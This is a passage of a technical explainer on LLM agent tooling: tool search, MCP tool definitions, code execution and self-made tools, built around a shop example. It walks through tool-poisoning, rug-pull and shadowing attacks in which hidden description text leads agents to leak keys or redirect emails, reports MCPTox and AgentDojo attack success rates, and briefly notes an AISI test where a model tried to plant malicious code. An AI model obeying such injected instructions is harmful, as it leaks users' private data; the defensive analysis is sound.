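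How the agent divides the task matters as much as the search program. In Arcade's Codex sessions, with a catalogue of only 100 tools, the first search returned every required tool in 304 of 327 sessions. Partee and colleagues attribute one of the 24 missed required calls to the ranking; in most cases, the agent hadn't asked for the tool.

### When the search misses

If no tool matches the search, Claude's API returns an empty list of references and no error message. The model can't tell whether the search missed a tool or the tool doesn't exist. It may search again with other words or tell the customer that the shop doesn't offer the service. It may also call an invented tool, as models did in When2Call.

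A search that returns a nearly suitable tool can do more harm than one that returns nothing. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a broken kettle, and the shop's exchange tool has the description "Generates an RMA with replacement SKU". The model searches for "swap broken item", which shares no words with that description, but BM25 finds `issue_refund` because its description mentions broken items. The model may then refund the customer €39 instead of arranging a replacement. The refund tool's code would accept the call, since the order and the amount are both correct.

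The shop can reduce these errors by adding "swap", "exchange" and "broken" to the exchange tool's description, following Anthropic's advice to use users' own words. It can also start the names of related tools with the same prefix, so that one search for `order_` finds the whole group. In the system prompt, it can instruct the model to try at least two different queries before telling a customer that something is impossible. A tool that hands the conversation to an employee should always stay loaded, because a model that has just failed to find one tool may also fail to find that one.

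The API doesn't report a failed search as an error, so developers also need a way to detect one. Anthropic recommends monitoring which tools Claude discovers. The shop could record every empty result and every conversation in which the model searched but called no tool, then use the search queries from these cases to improve the tool descriptions.

### Descriptions written to win

An operator who wants a tool chosen when it shouldn't be can use the same advice that helps an honest developer get a tool found. This matters once a catalogue contains tools from outside parties, because those parties write their own tool descriptions.

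A tool's description can influence both the search and the model's final choice. In the search, a description that contains many words from common requests will match more queries, and a party that registers several near-copies of a tool can fill most of the five places in the results. When the model then picks from the returned definitions, a claim in the description that the tool is the official or preferred option may sway it, since it has little other information.

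If the model calls the wrong tool, that tool's operator receives the arguments, which in the shop's case could include a customer's name and address. The operator also controls the result, which goes into the context window and may contain a prompt injection.

Tool search limits the reach of a malicious tool description. With a fixed list, every description is in the context window in every conversation, so a malicious one can affect requests unrelated to its tool. On Claude, a deferred description stays out of the context window until a search returns it. However, a shop testing its agent may miss a malicious description because it never triggers the query that loads it. At OpenAI, the names and descriptions of namespaces are always visible to the model, so the shop should write those itself.

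The shop can rewrite the descriptions of outside tools in neutral language before adding the tools to the catalogue. It can also allow only one tool for each sensitive job and keep that tool loaded, so that the model doesn't send customers' addresses to an outside courier tool it found through search. For other jobs, the shop's code can check which operator would receive the data in a call and block the call if the shop hasn't approved that operator for that kind of data.

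## MCP servers that change their own tools

The shop can review all 400 tools in its catalogue because its own application sends the definitions. If the shop connects its support agent to the courier company's server, the courier writes the definitions for that server's tools and can change them at any time.

Such connections usually run over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. TechInformed reports that ChatGPT, Cursor, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code have adopted it. Developers download its main programming libraries close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

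### How an application gets tools from a server

The host is the AI application, such as the shop's support agent or the code editor Cursor. Servers offer tools, and the host runs a separate client to connect to each server. A diagram by AAIF, a Linux Foundation project, shows a host with four clients for four servers.

Suppose the courier's server offers a tool for tracking parcels:

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request.
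2. The server returns its tool definitions.
3. The host puts them into the model's context window, next to the definitions of the shop's own tools.
4. When the model calls the tracking tool, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the arguments.
5. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the host passes to the model.

The courier's list could look like this:

```json
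{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "tools": [
    {"name": "track_parcel",
     "description": "Returns a parcel's location and expected delivery date.",
     "inputSchema": {
       "type": "object",
       "properties": {"tracking_number": {"type": "string"}},
       "required": ["tracking_number"]
     },
     "annotations": {"readOnlyHint": true}}
  ],
  "ttlMs": 300000,
  "cacheScope": "public"
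}
```

The `ttlMs` value means that the client can reuse the list for 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes, before it asks again.

Servers have ordinary reasons to change their tool lists. The courier, for example, may add a tool for redirecting parcels or reword a description that models keep misreading. To receive notice of changes, a client opens a stream with a `subscriptions/listen` request and sets `toolsListChanged` to true, as Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) explains. When the list changes, the server sends a `notifications/tools/list_changed` message. The message doesn't name the changed tools or include their new definitions, so the client has to request the list again.

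### The rules in the current version

The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. Its specification separates binding rules ("must") from recommendations ("should"). Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) includes these:

| Subject | Rule | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools | May change over time, but not from one connection to another or as a side effect of other requests | Yes |
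| Notice of a change | The server sends it to clients that have subscribed | No |
| Order of the list | Stays the same as long as the tools do | No |
| Annotations | The client treats them as untrusted unless it trusts the server | Yes |
| Consent | A person can refuse any tool call | No |
| Arguments | The client shows them to the user before it calls the server | No |

In the previous version, from November 2025, a client and server began with a handshake and could keep a session, and each connection could have its own list of tools. According to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the July version removed both the handshake and the session. The courier's server is therefore no longer allowed to reveal a `redirect_parcel` tool because of an earlier call to a login tool, but it may still return that tool when a request carries credentials that permit it.

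The July version also added the reuse period and the recommendation on order, which help clients keep their prompt caches intact. Clients now choose which change notices they receive.

None of this stops a malicious server, which can change a tool's definition without sending the notice. The client will still receive the new definition the next time it asks for the list. The consent rules in the table apply to calls, so they don't require a client to ask the user again when a definition changes.

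Annotations are hints about a tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data, can destroy data, is safe to repeat or reaches outside systems. A client might skip the confirmation for a read-only tool on a trusted server. If a tool has no annotations, the client should assume that it can destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems. But a server can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files. When the maintainers first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust. The maintainers settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

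### Instructions hidden in a description

With MCP, a third party writes text that enters the model's context window, and the third party can rewrite it after the user has approved the tool. *MCP Security Notification*, published by the security company Invariant Labs on 1 April 2025, described three ways to abuse this.

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions for the model in a tool's description. The user often sees only the tool's name or a short summary, while the model reads the whole description. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a server with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description directed the model to read two private files first and pass their contents in an extra text argument. One file held the credentials for the user's other MCP servers, and the other held a private key for logging in to remote computers. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call before sending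 both to the server, but even the expanded confirmation dialog did not show the full arguments.

Strict mode would not have helped, because the attacker wrote the schema and the stolen key was a valid value for one of its fields.

In a rug pull, a server gets the user's approval with a harmless tool definition and replaces it later. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a client to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server presented a harmless description at installation and replaced it with a malicious one after its second use. The client then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages without notice or approval.

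In shadowing, a tool description from one server changes how the model uses another server's tools. Invariant Labs paired a trusted email server with a malicious server offering an addition tool, whose description contained a false rule about the email tool. Cursor's agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The user never had to use the addition tool, and the altered address appeared only in the arguments of the email call.

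Servers can also interfere with each other by using the same tool names. Under MCP, tool names should be unique within a server, but two servers may both offer a tool called `search`. The NSA warns that a client may then pick the wrong one and run an attacker's code. The MCP specification recommends adding a prefix to tool names for each server. The client should choose the prefix itself, because two servers may also have the same name.

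In the shop, a poisoned `track_parcel` description could lead the model to misuse `issue_refund` or `send_email`. The refund code already checks the customer, the order and the amount, which would limit the damage. `send_email` is the easier target because it accepts any address. The shop can fix this by having the code take the address from the customer's account.

### Two cases outside the laboratory

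Programming teams often keep Cursor's list of MCP servers in a file shared with their code. The file gives the command that starts each server. Cursor asked the user to approve a server once but didn't ask again if somebody changed its command. Anyone who could edit the shared file could therefore add a harmless server, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then substitute a command that ran a program of their choice on the colleague's computer. The attack didn't have to deceive a model, because Cursor ran the new command itself. The security firm Check Point reported the flaw (CVE-2025-54136), and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3 in July 2025.

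The other case involved `postmark-mcp`, a third-party package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. The first fifteen versions worked as advertised. In September 2025 the developer released version 1.0.16, which sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The firm Koi Security discovered the copying. A new line in the server's code sent the copies, so the tool's name, description and schema could stay the same. In the shop, such copies would include customers' names, addresses and order details.

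Both attacks relied on trust users had given earlier. The NSA wrote in May 2026 that a trusted server's capabilities or access to data can often change without new approval, and that users are frequently unaware. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, also found that clients did not alert users when a definition changed. Besides swapped descriptions and altered code, it lists servers that redirect their traffic to an attacker's address, build on compromised software, or change in steps too small to raise an alarm.

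### How often models follow a poisoned description

The demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but not how often. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured the attacks' success rate using 45 real MCP servers and their 353 tools.

Each of the 1,348 test cases combines an ordinary request with a poisoned tool. The researchers put the poisoned tool's definition in the system prompt, next to the definitions of a real server's tools, and recorded the model's calls. The poisoned tool never ran. An attack succeeded if the model used one of the real tools to carry out the instructions in the poisoned description.

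Across 20 model settings, 36.5% of the attacks succeeded on average. The rate was 72.8% for o1-mini, 61.8% for GPT-4o mini and 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Attacks succeeded most often, at 46.7%, when they altered an argument in a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. Wang and colleagues suggest these attacks are harder to notice because the call itself still fits the request.

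Models almost never recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in under 3% of cases. When attacks failed, it was usually because the model ignored the hidden instruction. In 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool directly, which the benchmark doesn't count as a success, so the success rate understates how often the tool descriptions influenced the models.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable. Their results for Qwen3, which can run with or without reasoning, support this only in part:

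| Qwen3 model | Attack success without reasoning | Attack success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the rate by 22 to 35 points at every model size. Size had no consistent effect. The 14-billion-parameter model did better than the smallest, and the largest did better than the 32-billion-parameter model.

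The wording of the attack also affected how often it succeeded. The basic version succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 39% of the time, averaged over the three types of attack. Marking the hidden instruction as important cut this to 11%, while a different addition raised it to 48%. The same model could therefore look safe or unsafe depending on which wording a test used.

Wang and colleagues took attack texts from InjecAgent, a benchmark for instructions in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. The texts had almost no effect there, succeeding in 0.1% of cases on the smallest Qwen3 model with reasoning, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions. A model's resistance to malicious tool results therefore can't be inferred from its resistance to malicious descriptions, or vice versa.

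These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe GPT-6 or the current Claude models. The attacks were also fairly generic, and an attacker who tunes a description against a particular model may do better. *ToolHijacker*, summarised in *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), treats writing such descriptions as an optimisation problem. *Weighing the Envelope* also cites a comparison of agent frameworks (the software around the model) in which the choice of model made a significant difference but the choice of framework did not.

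Even if the model rarely obeyed a poisoned description, the shop would have a problem, because the description stays in place from one conversation to the next. If the shop sent 1,000 emails a day and the model obeyed a false rule about recipients 5% of the time, about 50 emails a day would go to the attacker.

### Matching defences to risks

MCPTox starts with the malicious description already in the prompt. Some defences try to keep such descriptions out of the prompt, while others limit which servers and tools the agent can reach.

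| Defence | Risk it meets | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of each approved definition | Swapped descriptions, new tools | New code behind an old definition; a description that was malicious when the user approved it |
| Anthropic's `mcp_tool_listing` block | Definitions that change during a conversation | Changes between conversations; new code |
| Signed package in a fixed version | Tampering by outsiders, unnoticed updates | A malicious release by the real publisher; servers that run elsewhere |
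| Gateway with a list of allowed tools | Calls to tools that nobody has approved | An approved tool that starts to behave differently |

### Fingerprints and recorded lists

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from a text. Any change to the text produces a different string. Invariant Labs recommended in 2025 that clients use hashes to check tool descriptions. The shop could do so with a few lines of code:

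```python
import hashlib, json

def fingerprint(tool):
    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()

def usable(server_url, tools, approved):
    return [t for t in tools
            if approved.get((server_url, t["name"])) == fingerprint(t)]
```

When an employee approves `track_parcel`, the shop stores the tool's fingerprint in `approved`. Each time the client fetches the courier's list, `usable` passes on only the tools whose definitions still match. It also drops new tools, since they have no stored fingerprint. The code sorts the fields before computing the fingerprint, so reordering them doesn't count as a change. The fingerprint covers the whole definition because an attacker can also hide instructions in the description of a single argument.

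The check can't distinguish a corrected typo from a hidden instruction, so a person has to review each change. The reviewer should compare the new text with the last approved version in a program that reveals invisible characters. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) warns that attackers can use zero-width characters and look-alike letters that a human reviewer would miss. If the shop connects dozens of servers that change every week, its employees may start approving changes without reading them.

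In September 2026 Anthropic added a way to keep a server's tool list fixed during a conversation. Anthropic's *MCP connector* lets Claude's API contact MCP servers directly, so the developer doesn't have to run a client. With the new feature, which is still in testing, a response begins with an `mcp_tool_listing` block whenever the API has fetched a server's tools, giving each tool's name, description and schema. The application sends this block back with the rest of the conversation, and the API then uses the recorded list instead of fetching the tools again.

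This would stop a server that swaps its description after the second use, but only within one conversation, because each new conversation fetches the list again. To keep the same list across conversations, the developer copies the tools from the block into the request's own configuration. The API then offers the model exactly those tools until the developer changes them. The shop could combine this with fingerprints by having an employee review the courier's list once a month and pin the approved version.

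Anthropic's connector also lets developers enable or disable tools by name. If the shop enables only `track_parcel`, a new `redirect_parcel` tool never reaches the model, but a new description for `track_parcel` does, unless the shop has pinned the list. If the shop instead disables only the tools it doesn't want, any new tool also reaches the model.

Pinning causes problems when the change is legitimate. If the courier adds a required postcode to `track_parcel`, the model will keep making calls without one, and the server will reject them. The shop should watch for these errors and review the new definition when they appear.

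Neither method would have caught `postmark-mcp`. The API still sends each call to the live server, which runs whatever code its operator has installed.

### Signatures, registries and gateways

If the server runs on the shop's own computers, the shop can pin the package to one version and read the code before each update. Pinning an earlier version would have protected users of `postmark-mcp`. It doesn't fully prevent a rug pull, because a single version can contain both a harmless description and a malicious one and switch between them, or download new text from the internet. If the courier runs the server, the shop can't inspect the code or pin its version.

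*MCPThreatHive* points out that MCP has no built-in way to tie a tool's description to a fixed version. ETDI and Secure Tool Manifest, two proposals cited in *AEGIS* (2026), would add digital signatures, which show who published a definition and that nobody has altered it since. ETDI also gives each definition a version that can't change, so an update needs a new version and new permission.

A signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest. The developer of `postmark-mcp` could have signed the malicious release with the same key as the fifteen good ones. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes related defences for registries, the directories where developers find servers, including verified registration, reputation scores and integrity checks. Verified registration makes it harder to impersonate another publisher. A reputation score would have made `postmark-mcp`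 look more trustworthy, since it had earned its users' trust before the malicious release.

The NSA advises organisations to prefer maintained projects, run servers locally where possible, and use the MCP Registry to make vetted servers available internally. The MCP project notes that many popular servers no longer have active maintainers, so their flaws may go unfixed.

A gateway is a program that sits between an organisation's clients and the servers they use. Since the July 2026 version, requests over HTTP must carry the method and the tool's name in their headers. A gateway can therefore let through `tools/call` requests for `track_parcel` and reject those for any other courier tool, without reading the rest of the message. This check can't detect whether `track_parcel` has kept its name but started to misuse the data. Servers that run on the user's own machine often don't communicate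 over HTTP, so calls to them don't pass through a network gateway.

A filter on outgoing connections covers part of this gap. If the shop had run `postmark-mcp` locally and let it connect only to Postmark, the tool could not have sent data to another server. But the hidden copies went out as ordinary emails through Postmark, so the filter would have let them pass. To catch them, the shop would have had to check each email's recipients. The NSA adds that security proxies built for MCP are still immature and recommends caution when using them with sensitive data.

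The shop can also limit the data it sends the courier. `track_parcel` needs only a tracking number, not the customer's name, address or order history. If the shop's code removes everything else from the call, a dishonest server can do less harm, whether the change was in the tool's description or the server's code.

### Who is responsible

The MCP specification leaves most enforcement of its security principles to the people who build hosts, clients and servers. The NSA quotes this line from the specification: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level."

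In their March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers describe tool annotations as hints that can help a client decide when to show a warning. If safety depends on an annotation being accurate, they say, the guarantee should come from access controls, network controls or a sandbox, which is a closed environment that restricts what a program can reach. They also argue that risk depends on the whole session, since users routinely combine tools from several servers and no annotation on a single tool can describe that combination.

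Their advice isn't yet common practice. According to the same post, most clients still trust a server once it is installed, and none of them showed annotations in their approval prompts. Developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as an obstacle and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more annotations than MCP has.

Invariant Labs and the NSA place more of the blame on the protocol. Invariant Labs called the trust in tool descriptions a fundamental flaw that needs fixing in the protocol, the server and the client. The NSA considers MCP's security too dependent on how carefully each developer implements the protocol.

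The maintainers are right that a protocol can't guarantee that a remote server's code matches its description. But a client can detect a swapped definition by comparing the old text with the new, since it receives both. A binding rule that clients must withhold a changed tool until someone approves it would take little work and would close the gap that the WhatsApp demonstration used. Until MCP has such a rule, the shop has to make the comparison in its own code or choose a host that does.

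## Code execution and tools the model writes for itself

The shop can catch a changed tool definition by comparing it with an approved copy. This check helps little when the tool runs whatever code the model writes, because the model can use the tool for something new in every conversation without the definition changing.

### One tool that can do almost anything

Anthropic's *Tool reference* lists two tools of this kind. The bash tool passes commands to a shell, a text interface for operating a computer, and the developer's application runs them. The code execution tool runs Python and shell commands in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers.

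A shell tool needs only one argument, a string containing the command. An agent whose only tool is a shell is still function calling in the narrow sense, because its tool list is fixed, but the list no longer limits what the agent can do.

Suppose the shop replaces its three tools with a shell on the computer that runs its website. The model can still look up order 4417 by querying the database, but it can also read every customer's address or delete the database. If the key for the payment service is in a file on that computer, the model can write its own refund request. That request bypasses the shop's `issue_refund` function, so the login check and the price limit never run, even if the shop keeps `issue_refund` as a tool alongside the shell.

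The shop therefore has to review the environment in which the code runs:

| Part of the environment | What code can do with it | A limit the shop could set |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read, change or delete them | A copy of the order data without names and addresses |
| Network | Send data out and act on other systems | No connection, or a short list of allowed hosts |
| Credentials | Act in the shop's name | No keys in the sandbox |

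The tool list matters again when the environment is restrictive enough. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a sandbox where the model can write any JavaScript program, but the program has no direct network access or general file system. The program can affect outside systems only through the tools the developer has enabled.

Limits on the sandbox don't help if the model can use another tool to get around them. In Anthropic's hosted agent service, a developer can restrict the sandbox to certain hosts. Since 7 October 2026, this restriction has also covered the service's web search and web fetch tools. Web fetch now opens only addresses that have already appeared in the session, for example in a user's message or a search result, and not those that appear only in the model's output. Without this rule, an attacker could use a malicious note to get the model to put a customer's data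 into a web address and open it, which would send the data to the attacker.

In a July 2026 cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a model tried to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the model didn't have to break out of its sandbox, because AISI had given it internet access to download tools. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

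### Calling other tools from code

Code can also call the developer's own tools. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes the exchange:

1. The model writes a Python program that calls the tools as functions.
2. The program starts in the sandbox.
3. When it reaches a tool call, it pauses, and the API sends the call to the application.
4. The application runs the tool and returns the result to the program, which continues.
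5. When the program ends, the model receives its final output.

The application runs the tools outside the sandbox, so the payment key can stay on the shop's computer. Tool results enter the model's context window only if the program prints them.

Anthropic's example is a question about which members of a 20-person team have exceeded their travel budget for the quarter. One tool lists the team, another returns a person's expenses, and a third returns the budget for a job level. A program for this could look as follows:

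```python
team = json.loads(await get_team_members({"department": "engineering"}))
over = []
for person in team:
    items = json.loads(await get_expenses(
        {"user_id": person["id"], "quarter": "Q3"}))
    budget = json.loads(await get_budget_by_level(
        {"level": person["level"]}))
    spent = sum(item["amount"] for item in items)
    if spent > budget["travel_limit"]:
        over.append({"name": person["name"], "spent": spent})
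print(json.dumps(over))
```

With ordinary calls, more than 2,000 expense lines would enter the context window, and the model would have to add them up itself. The program does the addition and returns only a list of the two or three people who overspent. According to Anthropic, this reduces 200 kilobytes of raw data to one kilobyte of results.

Anthropic also counts 20 separate rounds with the model for the ordinary method. That overstates the difference, since a model can request all 20 lookups in one response. The results of those parallel calls would still fill the context window with expense lines.

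### When code saves tokens

The savings on whole tasks are smaller than in the budget example. In 2025 Anthropic reported that average use on complex research tasks fell from 43,588 to 27,297 tokens, or by 37%. Its current documentation gives these results, all from its own tests:

| Task | Effect on tokens or cost | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA) | 24% fewer input tokens | 11% better on average |
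| Project management with 75 tools | About 38% fewer billed input tokens | None |
| τ²-bench | About 8% higher cost | None |

Code didn't help on τ²-bench because the agent makes only one or two calls per turn and has to read each result before deciding what to do next. A refund conversation at the shop works the same way. A weekly check of 300 delayed parcels would suit code much better, because the program can apply one rule to all of them and return the few that need attention.

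A loop also covers every item on its list, and its sums are exact. A model making a separate call for each of 20 employees, with an independent 1% chance of forgetting each one, would cover everyone only about 82% of the time.

If a program's rule is wrong, the program applies it to every case. Anthropic's program, like the one above, adds up all the expenses that the tool returns and compares the total with the travel limit. If the tool also returned the cost of a laptop, the program could wrongly report that an employee had exceeded the limit. A model reading the individual expenses might notice the laptop, but here it receives only a name and a total. The developer can reduce this risk by documenting what each tool returns, and the program can print the evidence behind each result.

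Keeping tool results out of the context window also reduces exposure to prompt injection. If a program totals the prices of 300 orders and returns only the sum, the model doesn't see the customers' notes, which could contain malicious instructions. However, Anthropic warns of code injection if a program runs text from a tool result as code.

### Deciding which tools code may call

The `allowed_callers` field in each tool definition determines whether the model can call the tool directly, from code, or both. OpenAI uses the same field name.

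| Permitted route | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calls only (the default) | `["direct"]` | `["direct"]` |
| Calls from code only | `["code_execution_20260120"]` | `["programmatic"]` |
| Both | Both values | Both values |

The shop could let code call `get_order` but require the model to call `issue_refund` directly. OpenAI recommends direct calls by default for anything that changes data or needs approval, to preserve "a clear authorization boundary".

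Anthropic's setting may not be a hard limit. Its documentation describes the first two settings as guiding Claude towards one way of calling a tool, whereas OpenAI's states that only code can call a tool marked `programmatic`. In both APIs, a call from code includes a `caller` field that identifies the program that made it. The shop's code should check this field and reject any `issue_refund` call from a program.

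Some controls on ordinary tool calls don't work when code makes the calls. Anthropic doesn't support strict mode for tools that code can call, presumably because a running program builds the arguments, so there are no tokens to mask. A developer also can't force a call from code or limit the response to one call. The shop's own checks on arguments and permissions still work, because every call passes through its application.

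Waiting for approval can also lead to duplicate refunds. Claude's program stops waiting for a tool result after about four minutes, and Claude typically tries the call again. If code could call `issue_refund` and an employee took ten minutes to approve a €10 partial refund on the kettle, the shop could receive the request twice. The function would reject a second full refund, but two €10 refunds would fit within the €39 price. OpenAI advises developers to make calls safe to repeat, which the shop could do by giving each intended refund its own identifier and paying it only once.

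The shop's code can check each call, but a person will find it harder to judge them when a program makes hundreds. A refund that looks sensible on its own may be one of 300 selected by a faulty condition in the program. The reviewer would have to read the program as well. The shop could also limit how many refunds one program may request.

### Tools for the task at hand

Once a model can write and run code, it can save a program and use it as a tool. Researchers were building such agents by 2023. Voyager learned reusable code skills in Minecraft and accepted a skill when the game showed that it had completed the task. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, a model wrote a helper function, checked it against labelled examples and reused it for questions of the same type (described in Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics*).

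In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) let an agent write tools while it repaired software. They started from mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines that gives the model only a shell. They added instructions to the prompt on how to write a script and use it as a tool, with a note that the tool need not be useful for anything else. They also added a message after every step telling the model to consider whether a new or revised tool would help.

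One of the resulting tools edits files and prints a warning if it can't find the text it is meant to replace. The standard command `sed` reports success in this case, so a model may proceed as if it had fixed the code. Another tool displays library records stored in a specialised format, which helped the agent diagnose a bug in a book catalogue.

On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, all four models solved more with their own tools, at a similar cost in most cases:

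| Model | Shell only | With self-made tools | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 → $0.48 |

On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, the agent solved 45.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. SWE-agent, which has hand-made tools and close to 7,000 lines of code, solved 43.6% with the same model. The difference is about 16 of 731 problems and could be due to chance, but the much simpler program did at least as well.

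In a separate test on 50 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% without making its own tools, 64% when only the opening prompt mentioned them, and 76% with the reminder after each step. The reminder seems to matter, but the 14-point gain is probably an overestimate, since the same model gained only 4.8 points on the full benchmark. GPT-5 Nano fell from 44% to 14% on the 50 problems because it didn't understand the purpose of making tools and often got stuck in a loop.

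In Live-SWE-agent, the list of tool definitions never changes. The model writes a script and runs it through the shell, so the application receives a command such as `python /tmp/edit.py`. The command's effect depends on the file's contents when it runs, and the model can rewrite the file between two identical commands. Approving the command by name would be as unreliable as approving `postmark-mcp` by its tool definition.

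Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after each problem. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) also describes these tools as used mainly within a single problem. Discarding them wastes useful work, but it prevents a faulty tool from affecting the next repair.

### Tools that stay for later tasks

TEAL, a 2026 system by Yang and colleagues, answers questions about data lakes (large collections of tables, documents and raw files) and saves its tools for reuse. In one example, the answer is spread across 52 files with irregular headers, mixed in with thousands of others. An agent without saved tools has to find and clean those files again for every new question.

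TEAL builds its library before the agent goes into use:

1. A worker agent attempts a batch of questions with the tools it has.
2. One agent explores the data and proposes generally useful tools, such as a searchable catalogue. Another reads the worker's attempts and proposes fixes for specific problems.
3. Other agents write the tools, test them and update the instructions for using them.
4. The worker tries the questions again, and TEAL decides which changes to keep.

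TEAL has no answer key. It keeps a change if, on at least one question, the worker uses the tool, still finishes without taking many more steps, and doesn't replace its earlier answer with one that has weaker evidence. Another model judges the evidence.

Yang and colleagues compared TEAL with ISE, a method that keeps every tool that runs without an error. These are the scores for Claude Sonnet 5 with at most 15 steps per question:

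| Method | KramaBench | LakeQA |
|---|---|---|
| No saved tools | 63.2% | 35.8% |
| ISE | 66.8% | 25.8% |
| TEAL | 72.5% | 57.5% |

ISE did worse on LakeQA than having no saved tools. It had kept a search tool that worked once on a simple query, but 121 of the tool's 126 calls in the test timed out, and the agent used up its steps waiting for them.

The catalogue tool is one source of TEAL's gains. For a question about violent crime in Albany County, the agent used it to find the right table with one search and finished within four steps, compared with nine or ten without the tool. The worker also needed instructions on how to use the tools. Without them, TEAL's KramaBench score fell to 68.7%.

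The advantage shrinks when the agent has more steps. With 30 steps, Sonnet 5 scored 59.6% on LakeQA without saved tools, 64.2% with a library built under a 30-step limit, and 68.3% with one built under a 20-step limit. Yang and colleagues suggest that a tight limit makes it easier to tell useful tools from useless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and checked the tools in all these tests, so the results don't show that Sonnet could have built them itself.

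### Errors that stay with the tool

TEAL's checks show that a tool helped on the questions at hand, but the tool may still be wrong on other inputs. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tools during short series of tasks, then tested 222 of the tools on inputs the model hadn't seen. Of those tools, 215 were wrong on every unseen input.

Hand-written tools passed all of these tests, so it was possible to pass them. On unusual or malformed inputs, the faulty tools ran without an error about half the time. A tool that the model has fitted to one example can return the right answer for that example, in which case checking the finished task doesn't reveal the fault.

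The study used one small model, and its agents completed only about a third of their graded tasks, so the 97% failure rate doesn't carry over to stronger models. But *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models also struggled to write precise tool interfaces or working code in one attempt. Live-SWE-agent and TEAL both let models revise their tools after using them.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that such libraries only grow, so a dangerous tool stays if it proves useful. This is partly true of TEAL. It reverses changes that fail its checks, but its agents can only propose adding, revising or promoting tools, not removing one that has passed. A developer can still delete a dangerous tool if someone notices the danger.

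At the shop, a saved tool might calculate refunds for partial returns. Suppose a customer buys three items at €30 each with a €15 discount, pays €75 and returns two of them. The right refund is €50. A tool that ignores discounts calculates €60, which `issue_refund` accepts because it is less than the customer paid. The shop would overpay €2,000 on 200 such returns, and the tool would have passed any test that used only full-price orders.

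The shop should test the tool on past orders for which an employee has worked out the refund, including discounted ones, and repeat the test whenever the model revises the tool. A saved tool makes the mistake easier to repair because the shop can correct one file and recalculate every refund the tool produced. A model that works out each refund from scratch could make a different mistake each time.

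## AgentDojo and CaMeL, where tools are fixed before untrusted text is read

A model that has read malicious text can misuse any tool it still has, including tools it wrote itself. A developer can limit the damage by choosing the agent's tools before it reads anything an outsider could have written. Researchers tested a simple version of this in 2024 with AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and others published in 2025, goes further by having a model write the whole plan as a program before any outside text comes in.

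### Attacks in four simulated workplaces

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four environments with invented data and gave an agent tools to work in them.

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Example of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | Send a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (workplace chat and web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
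| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | Send the attacker as much money as possible |

AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same environment, which gives

$$40\times 6+21\times 5+20\times 7+16\times 9=629$$

test cases. The attacker's text sits in data that the agent has to read for its task, such as an email or a web page.

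The benchmark measures the share of user tasks the agent solves when nobody attacks it, the share of attacked cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects, and the attack success rate, which is the share of cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal. Ordinary code checks the results by inspecting the final data, because a model acting as judge might also obey the injected text.

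These are some of the 2024 results, for an attack text that posed as an important message from the user and told the model to do the attacker's task first:

| Model | Solved without attack | Solved under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
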